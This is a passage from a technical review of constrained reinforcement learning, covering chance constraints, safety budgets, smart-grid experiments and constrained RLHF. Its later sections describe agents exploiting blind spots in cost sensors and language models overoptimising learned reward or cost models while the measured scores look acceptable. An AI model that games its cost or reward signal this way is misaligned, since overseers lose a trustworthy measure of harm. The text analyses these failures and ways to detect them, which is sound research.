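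The paper doesn't specify whether the safety level in its plots is the share of safe steps or the share of safe runs. Its description of the results suggests steps, because the average reached 0.999 before the band of one standard deviation around it moved above that level. If each run counted only as safe or unsafe, the band could lie above 0.999 only when all 500 runs were safe, and it would then have no width.

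A policy that is safe on 99.9% of steps averages 0.1 unsafe steps in a 100-step run. By the team's theorem, that guarantees only a 90% chance of avoiding a given obstacle for the whole run. Even 500 safe runs out of 500 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the policy has at least a 99.4% chance of completing a run safely. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the algorithm finds good weights automatically, but it doesn't confirm a 99.9% chance of staying safe for a whole run.

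In a second test, the team trained a policy on a simplified model of a wheeled robot and ran it in a realistic simulator, on a 100 by 60 metre map. The robot slowed down on a bridge surrounded by water, sped up afterwards and reached the goal without hitting anything. It drifted from the planned path in fast turns because the training model left out how hard such turns are for this type of robot. One successful trip is encouraging but can't show that the failure rate is small.

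The paper's listing of the stochastic algorithm has the wrong sign in the multiplier update, so the multiplier would rise when the agent is safer than required and fall when it is less safe. The main text gives the correct update for implementing the method.

### Constraining the probability directly

An engineer can avoid the loss from clustering by counting only the first unsafe step of each run. The expected count then equals the probability of an unsafe run. The agent needs one extra piece of state to record whether a violation has already happened. A chance constraint is thus an expectation constraint with a suitable cost. The Safety Gym limit is weak more because of what it counts and how much it allows than because it uses an average.

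Chen and colleagues instead derived a formula for how the probability of a fully safe run changes with the policy. The formula is essentially the ordinary policy gradient for a single reward of 1, given at the end of a run with no unsafe step. The basic version of their method learns about safety only from fully safe runs, since any violation sets the safety part of the update to zero. Their second version estimates the chance of staying safe for the rest of the run, so it can also learn from the safe beginning of a run that later becomes unsafe.

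They also bounded the reward that the 2019 method gives up. Let P\* be the best return under the chance constraint, P̂ the best return under the tightened average constraint, and λ̂ the optimal multiplier of the tightened problem, with safety measured as the average share of safe steps. For policies flexible enough to represent any behaviour,

P̂ ≤ P\* ≤ P̂ + λ̂ · δT / (T + 1).

The first inequality holds because every policy that meets the tightened constraint also meets the chance constraint. The second holds because any policy that meets the chance constraint is safe on at least a share 1 − δ of its steps, on average, so P\* can't exceed the best return under that looser limit. Loosening the limit from 1 − δ/(T + 1) to 1 − δ changes it by δT/(T + 1), and each unit of loosening can add at most λ̂ to the return. The possible loss is small when safety is easy to achieve, but when safety is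 hard to achieve, λ̂ can be large, and the possible loss may then be large even if δ is small.

Chen and colleagues required a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 for the whole landing, with a target probability of 95%. They trained each method ten times and evaluated every trained policy on 200 landings.

| Method | Landings that stayed below the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
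| Average constraint | 89.0% |
| Probability constraint, basic version | 93.3% |
| Probability constraint, second version | 95.3% |

If the team had used the tightened threshold for the average constraint and the policy had met it, the 2019 theorem would guarantee at least 95%. The result was 89.0%, so either the team used a looser threshold, which would make the comparison unfair to the 2019 method, or training failed to meet the tightened one, which would confirm that the tightened constraint is hard to satisfy in practice.

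Even with direct constraints, the convergence proof by Chen and colleagues covers only the average of all the policies produced during training, as with other primal-dual methods. The final policy might therefore be less than 95% safe.

### A budget for every run

*Saute RL* (2022), by Sootla and colleagues, goes further and aims for constraints that hold with probability one. It gives the policy an extra input, the safety budget remaining in the current run. Each unsafe step reduces this budget, and the method changes the objective so that an optimal policy must stay within the budget in every run. With a budget of 25, the robot that has 25 unsafe steps in every run would meet the constraint, and the one with an occasional disaster would violate it.

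Calvo-Fullana's state augmentation guarantees only that the constraints hold on average over the long run, so the agent can make up for a bad period later. A safety budget doesn't allow this, so it is better suited to cases where harm is irreversible.

A policy trained with a safety budget only approximates the optimal one, so the deployed network may exceed the budget. An anytime constraint is stricter because it must hold with probability one at every step of a run. Yu and colleagues credit McMahan and Zhu (2024) with planning and learning algorithms for such constraints, and with proofs that the general problem is computationally hard.

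### Safety during training

All these guarantees apply to a policy only after training. Paternain and colleagues write that they address "learning safety" and not learning safely. Their agent may hit obstacles thousands of times before it learns to avoid them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital corridor.

A later paper on safety budgets, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), considers it next to impossible to avoid violations completely when an agent starts without a model of its surroundings. The agent will almost certainly enter unsafe regions while learning where they are. Methods that eliminate violations usually need strong assumptions, such as a finite set of states, a partial model or a safe policy to start from. The paper aims only to reduce the number of violations, by changing the safety budget during training.

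In *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021) identify two obstacles to learning safely. Standard methods restart the system after every trial, but a working power network or factory robot often can't be restarted. The trials must also be safe. They offer theory for the first obstacle and a preliminary experiment on the second.

Restarts matter because the objective and the constraint are defined from a fixed starting state. Without them, each trial begins wherever the last one ended. The team proved that the policy update still points in a helpful direction if the policy visits similar states from there as it would from the fixed starting state. The states must be more similar as training approaches the optimum, where the gradient becomes small. This condition is easier to meet when the starting state quickly stops affecting which states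 the system visits, or when the discount factor is close to 1.

These results are weaker than they first appear. The theorem can guarantee an improvement only when the difference between the two sets of visits is below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper's numerical example, a system that takes 50 steps to mix needs γ of about 0.99 just to bring the difference down to 0.5. The result for the multiplier compares the expected safe time from the two starting states, which is never negative, but the actual update depends on whether that time is above or below the threshold. The team acknowledges that its conditions are hard to check, partly because one of them depends on the probability of the least visited state, which safety requirements can push close to zero.

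Calvo-Fullana and colleagues started λ at the high value of 20 to encourage safe trials. This gives safety most of the weight at first, and reward gains weight as λ falls. In a single run through a field of round obstacles, the agent reached the goal after about 750 steps, and its running share of safe steps stayed above the required 0.99. It still entered obstacles occasionally, and a share of 0.99 would have allowed seven unsafe steps in that time, the first of which might destroy a real robot. The team presents the experiment as preliminary and leaves guarantees for safe trials to future work.

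The paper also misprints the threshold it takes from the 2019 work. For γ = 0.95, T = 100 and δ = 0.001, the printed formula allows a discounted total of about 0.02 unsafe steps, more than 3,000 times the correct value of 0.000006.

### Per-step safety and average limits

Calvo-Fullana makes a narrower claim in a more recent paper, *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, written with Amaya-Corredor and Jonsson. They reserve the name "safe RL" for methods that satisfy constraints at every step. They place their own method in a second category, average-constrained RL, which permits temporary violations if the long-term average stays within bounds. They recommend average-constrained RL for managing shared resources, such as power grid capacity, where brief spikes are acceptable.

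The distinction is useful, but the paper wrongly lists constrained policy optimization (CPO) among the per-step methods. CPO limits the expected total cost of a run, so Chen and colleagues are right to group it with the methods that use cumulative constraints. The confusion may come from the word "step", since CPO tries to satisfy its constraint at every policy update, not at every moment of a run.

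By the 2026 paper's test, an ordinary limit on average cost does not suit a robot that works beside people. Such a robot needs the tightened threshold from 2019, a direct limit on the probability of harm, or a budget that holds in every run.

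## Does writing constraints avoid reward misspecification or move it?

Every limit discussed so far relies on a cost signal that records harm correctly, and designers often get such signals wrong. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the signal a designer writes down and what the designer wants. A designer who wants a robot to deliver parcels quickly without hitting people has three tasks:

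- Choose what to measure, such as the contacts that a bumper records.
- Set the acceptable level, such as one contact per 1,000 trips.
- Weight the goals against each other, by deciding how much speed is worth one more contact.

Constraints let the designer set the required level of each measured quantity directly, and the algorithm finds the weights. But the designer still has to choose what to measure. If a robot's bumper misses some contacts, for example, the algorithm can't detect the error.

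### Finding weights by hand

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it is to weight penalties against the main reward. They trained video-game characters to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They subtracted a penalty for each broken requirement and tried seven sizes of each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

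With the marker requirement alone, all seven agents met it and several also did well at the task. With the marker and lava requirements, only 2 of 49 agents met both and did well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did. Seven values per penalty is a coarse grid, so good weights may lie between the tested ones, and an expert would search more cleverly. But the number of training runs grows quickly with a finer grid, reaching 1,000 with ten values for each of three penalties.

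Their alternative uses costs that equal 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so the designer can write the threshold as a percentage. With adaptive multipliers, the agents solved the task under each of five requirements separately. Under all five at once, the agent met the requirements but settled into a trivial behaviour and never learned to reach the goal. The team solved this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and by using that constraint's multiplier to weight the main reward as well. The original problem already favoured reaching the goal, so the fault lay in the training rather than the specification, but someone still had to notice it.

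### The smart-grid experiment

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson tested fixed weights on energy management in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*. They simulated a district of seven buildings with solar panels and batteries. Each building's agent observes the current demand, battery charge and electricity price, and decides how much energy to take from the grid and the battery. It can also postpone demand. The agents minimise the cost of electricity under two constraints:

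- The district's average grid consumption must stay at or below 27% of peak demand.
- In each building, the energy delivered must equal demand on average over the long run.

The team trained two state-augmented policies, one for ordinary buildings and one for buildings with twice the demand. In operation, each building updates its own copy of the grid multiplier and averages it with its neighbours' copies.

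For comparison, the team trained 414 agents, each with a different fixed pair of multipliers. Only 7 stayed within the grid limit and kept postponed demand from growing. The state-augmented policies stayed within the grid limit in all ten test runs. Their electricity cost was within 0.2% of what the same policies achieved with a central controller that had data on the whole district's consumption.

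The seven successful pairs are scattered. With a grid multiplier of 13, demand multipliers of −15 and −20 worked, but nothing in between did. (The demand multiplier can be negative because its constraint is an equality.) If only the weights mattered, the successful pairs would probably lie close together, so some of the failures may come from noisy training. One run per pair isn't enough to tell which failures are due to noise and which to the weights.

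The same two policies also ran in districts of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings. The running time grew in proportion to the number of buildings, and the multipliers converged to a common value each time. This works because one building's actions never change another building's state. Robots sharing a workspace don't satisfy this condition, as the paper acknowledges, so the scaling result doesn't apply to them.

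### What a single reward can't express

A search for weights can also fail because no correct weights exist, as in the monitoring problem. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal can capture every goal. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári concludes that this is too limiting for problems with constraints, because a CMDP can't in general be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions.

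Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express a constrained task, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. They define a task as a ranking of all policies. In a constrained task, every policy that meets the limit ranks above every policy that breaks it. Reward determines the order of the policies that meet the limit, and closeness to the limit determines the order of the rest.

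The delivery robot from earlier shows why. As the share of trips on route A rises from zero, the policy improves until the share reaches one quarter, then gets worse because it breaks the limit. A single reward gives each route a fixed value, so the policy's average score changes in a straight line as the share grows and can't rise and then fall.

The result depends on what counts as a task. If a task only specifies which policy should be optimal, then for any deterministic policy, some reward makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as a ranking of policies, because training rarely finds the exact optimum and the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The result also assumes a fixed set of states, so a designer can get around it by adding the accumulated cost to the state, as safety budgets do. An adaptive multiplier avoids the problem by changing the reward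 over time. This is consistent with *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs*, which rules out only rewards that stay the same over time, for a wider class of goals that includes constrained ones.

Constraints can express goals that fixed weights can't, but the designer may still express the wrong goal. In *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024), Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, including Calvo-Fullana and Paternain, specified a patrol for a team of robots using only thresholds. At least one robot must be in each zone for a given share of the time. There is no main reward, and the designer has no weights to choose. But a robot counts as monitoring a zone whenever it is inside, even if it is facing a wall.

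### When the cost signal is wrong

A dual method trains the agent on a weighted reward, so the agent can exploit a faulty cost signal just as it can exploit a faulty reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's cost is the number of minor collisions, limited to an average of one per trip. Its sensor detects 80% of the collisions on route A. Route C runs through a corridor where the sensor detects none.

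| Route | Reward | True collisions | Recorded collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 0 |

If C is closed, the robot can take route A on about 31% of its trips before the recorded average reaches 1. The true average is then 1.25. The designer can correct for this error by lowering the limit to 0.8.

If C is open, the best policy takes A on 31% of trips and C on the rest. The sensor still records an average of one collision per trip, but the true average is 4, the same as with no limit. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because even with a limit of zero, the robot would take C every time.

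The problem isn't visible in the multiplier either. Its optimal value is 1.25 when C is closed and only 0.31 when C is open, because the blind corridor makes the recorded limit easy to meet. A small multiplier may mean that a constraint is actually easy to satisfy, or that the agent has found a blind spot.

One advantage of a constraint is that it gives the agent no reason to look for more blind spots once the recorded cost is safely below the limit. An agent rewarded for every reduction in recorded cost always has that reason. In the example, however, the need to meet the limit is enough to send the robot into the corridor.

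### Postponing demand forever

The smart-grid problem has a loophole of this kind. Buildings can meet a cap on consumption by postponing demand forever, which would leave residents without power. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues added the demand constraint to rule this out.

Agents that could not coordinate kept the district below its cap but failed the demand constraint, and unmet demand kept growing. Each building compared its own consumption with an equal share of the cap. The two buildings with twice the demand needed more than that share, so their grid multipliers rose to 15, the highest value the team allowed. When neighbours averaged their multipliers, unmet demand stabilised. Because the two requirements were separate, the team could see which one had failed, which a single combined score might have hidden.

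The demand constraint also has a loophole. It requires unmet demand to average zero over the long run, which only stops the backlog from growing steadily, so a building that always runs a week behind would satisfy it. That delay might be acceptable for charging a car, but not for heating a home in winter. To rule it out, the designer has to think of adding another signal, such as the longest wait.

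### Relaxing limits and learning them

Resilient constrained RL is meant for limits that the designer has set too tightly. It lets the algorithm loosen a limit in exchange for a penalty. Suppose the original delivery robot, with only routes A and B and a correct cost signal, incurs a penalty of u² for exceeding its limit by u. Each extra unit of permitted cost adds 1 to its reward, so its net gain is u − u², which is largest at u = 0.5. The designer no longer needs to know the exact limit but has to choose the size of the penalty, which is again a weight.

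Roy and colleagues describe a related 2020 method by Calian and colleagues that adjusts how fast the multipliers change, so that a constraint the agent can't satisfy after some time becomes soft. This is sensible for a preference but risky for a safety requirement, because the constraints that are hardest to satisfy are relaxed first. Neither approach helps when a sensor can't detect the violation.

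Learning constraints from demonstrations comes closer to solving the problem of what to measure. The algorithm looks for actions that would have earned reward but that human experts avoided. If human couriers take route B and never the faster route C, a learner could infer that C is off limits even though the sensor records nothing there. But the demonstrations don't show why the couriers avoid C. If the reason is a locked door, the inferred constraint is wrong once someone opens it. Demonstrations also contain little evidence about harmful shortcuts that no human would think of or could take.

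### Capping a proxy reward

Language-model training provides direct evidence of what happens when an agent optimises a learned signal too far. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model is imperfect, too much optimisation can lower true quality. To study this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked how the gold score changed as a language model optimised the second one.

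Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) turned this problem into a constraint in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they maximised either reward alone, the quality of the text rose until a turning point, which they call the proxy point, and then fell.

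One constrained method keeps the model as close as possible to its original version while holding each reward at its proxy point. If a reward goes past that point, its multiplier can become negative and push the reward back down. The constrained approach reportedly improved evaluation scores.

However, a cap protects against a faulty reward only if the designer has a better measure for setting it. To find the proxy points, the researchers needed the quality measure that the rewards stood in for. They trained the model several times and fitted a surface to the results, which also showed that the best point for the two rewards together differs from their separate turning points. A version that takes less computation searches for the points during a single run, but it also uses the quality measure. That measure was an average of automatic scores for wording and variety, not human ratings.

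*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the method as a baseline, with a reward model based on a language model, and used a gold model to find the proxy point.

### Limits on harm in language models

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts a constraint on harmful answers. It trains a reward model on human labels for helpfulness and a cost model on separate human labels for harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the training method as essentially PPO-Lagrangian with these two learned signals.

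One of the main arguments for constraints is that a designer can set the limit in understandable units, such as 25 unsafe steps per episode. Learning the cost weakens this argument, because a learned cost score has no natural unit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a cost model that learns from pairs of responses in which one is labelled less safe. These comparisons determine only the difference in cost between two responses to the same prompt. To set a meaningful threshold, developers need further information, such as labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe.

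Researchers have also applied duality to language models. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues, including Ribeiro, report that primal-dual methods often fail to converge on constrained alignment problems. They proved that their own dual method can find an optimal constrained policy, up to an error that depends on how flexible the language model is, and tested it on two public preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Ties like the delivery robot's are less of a problem here because training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which in theory leaves only one best policy for each multiplier. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this structure to compute the optimal multiplier first and then solve a single unconstrained problem.

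Other researchers have tightened the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor to Safe RLHF that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both address the weakness of averages, but a stricter limit on the cost model's scores won't catch a harmful answer that the model rates as safe.

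*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes Pythia-70m, a very small language model, using a ready-made cost model to score harm. The multiplier responds to the average of those scores. When such a constraint holds, the cost model rates the answers as acceptable on average, but they may still be harmful.

The optimality proof by Zhang, Li and colleagues also takes the constraint signals as given, so it leaves open whether a language model learns to exploit them. Researchers could test this with the design that Gao and colleagues used for reward models. They would train a language model against a cost model and have a separate judge rate the harm in its answers at regular intervals. If the judge found increasing harm while the cost score stayed below its limit, the language model would be exploiting a blind spot in the cost model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),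 a textbook-style overview, recommends similar checks, including new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, for any system trained with RLHF.
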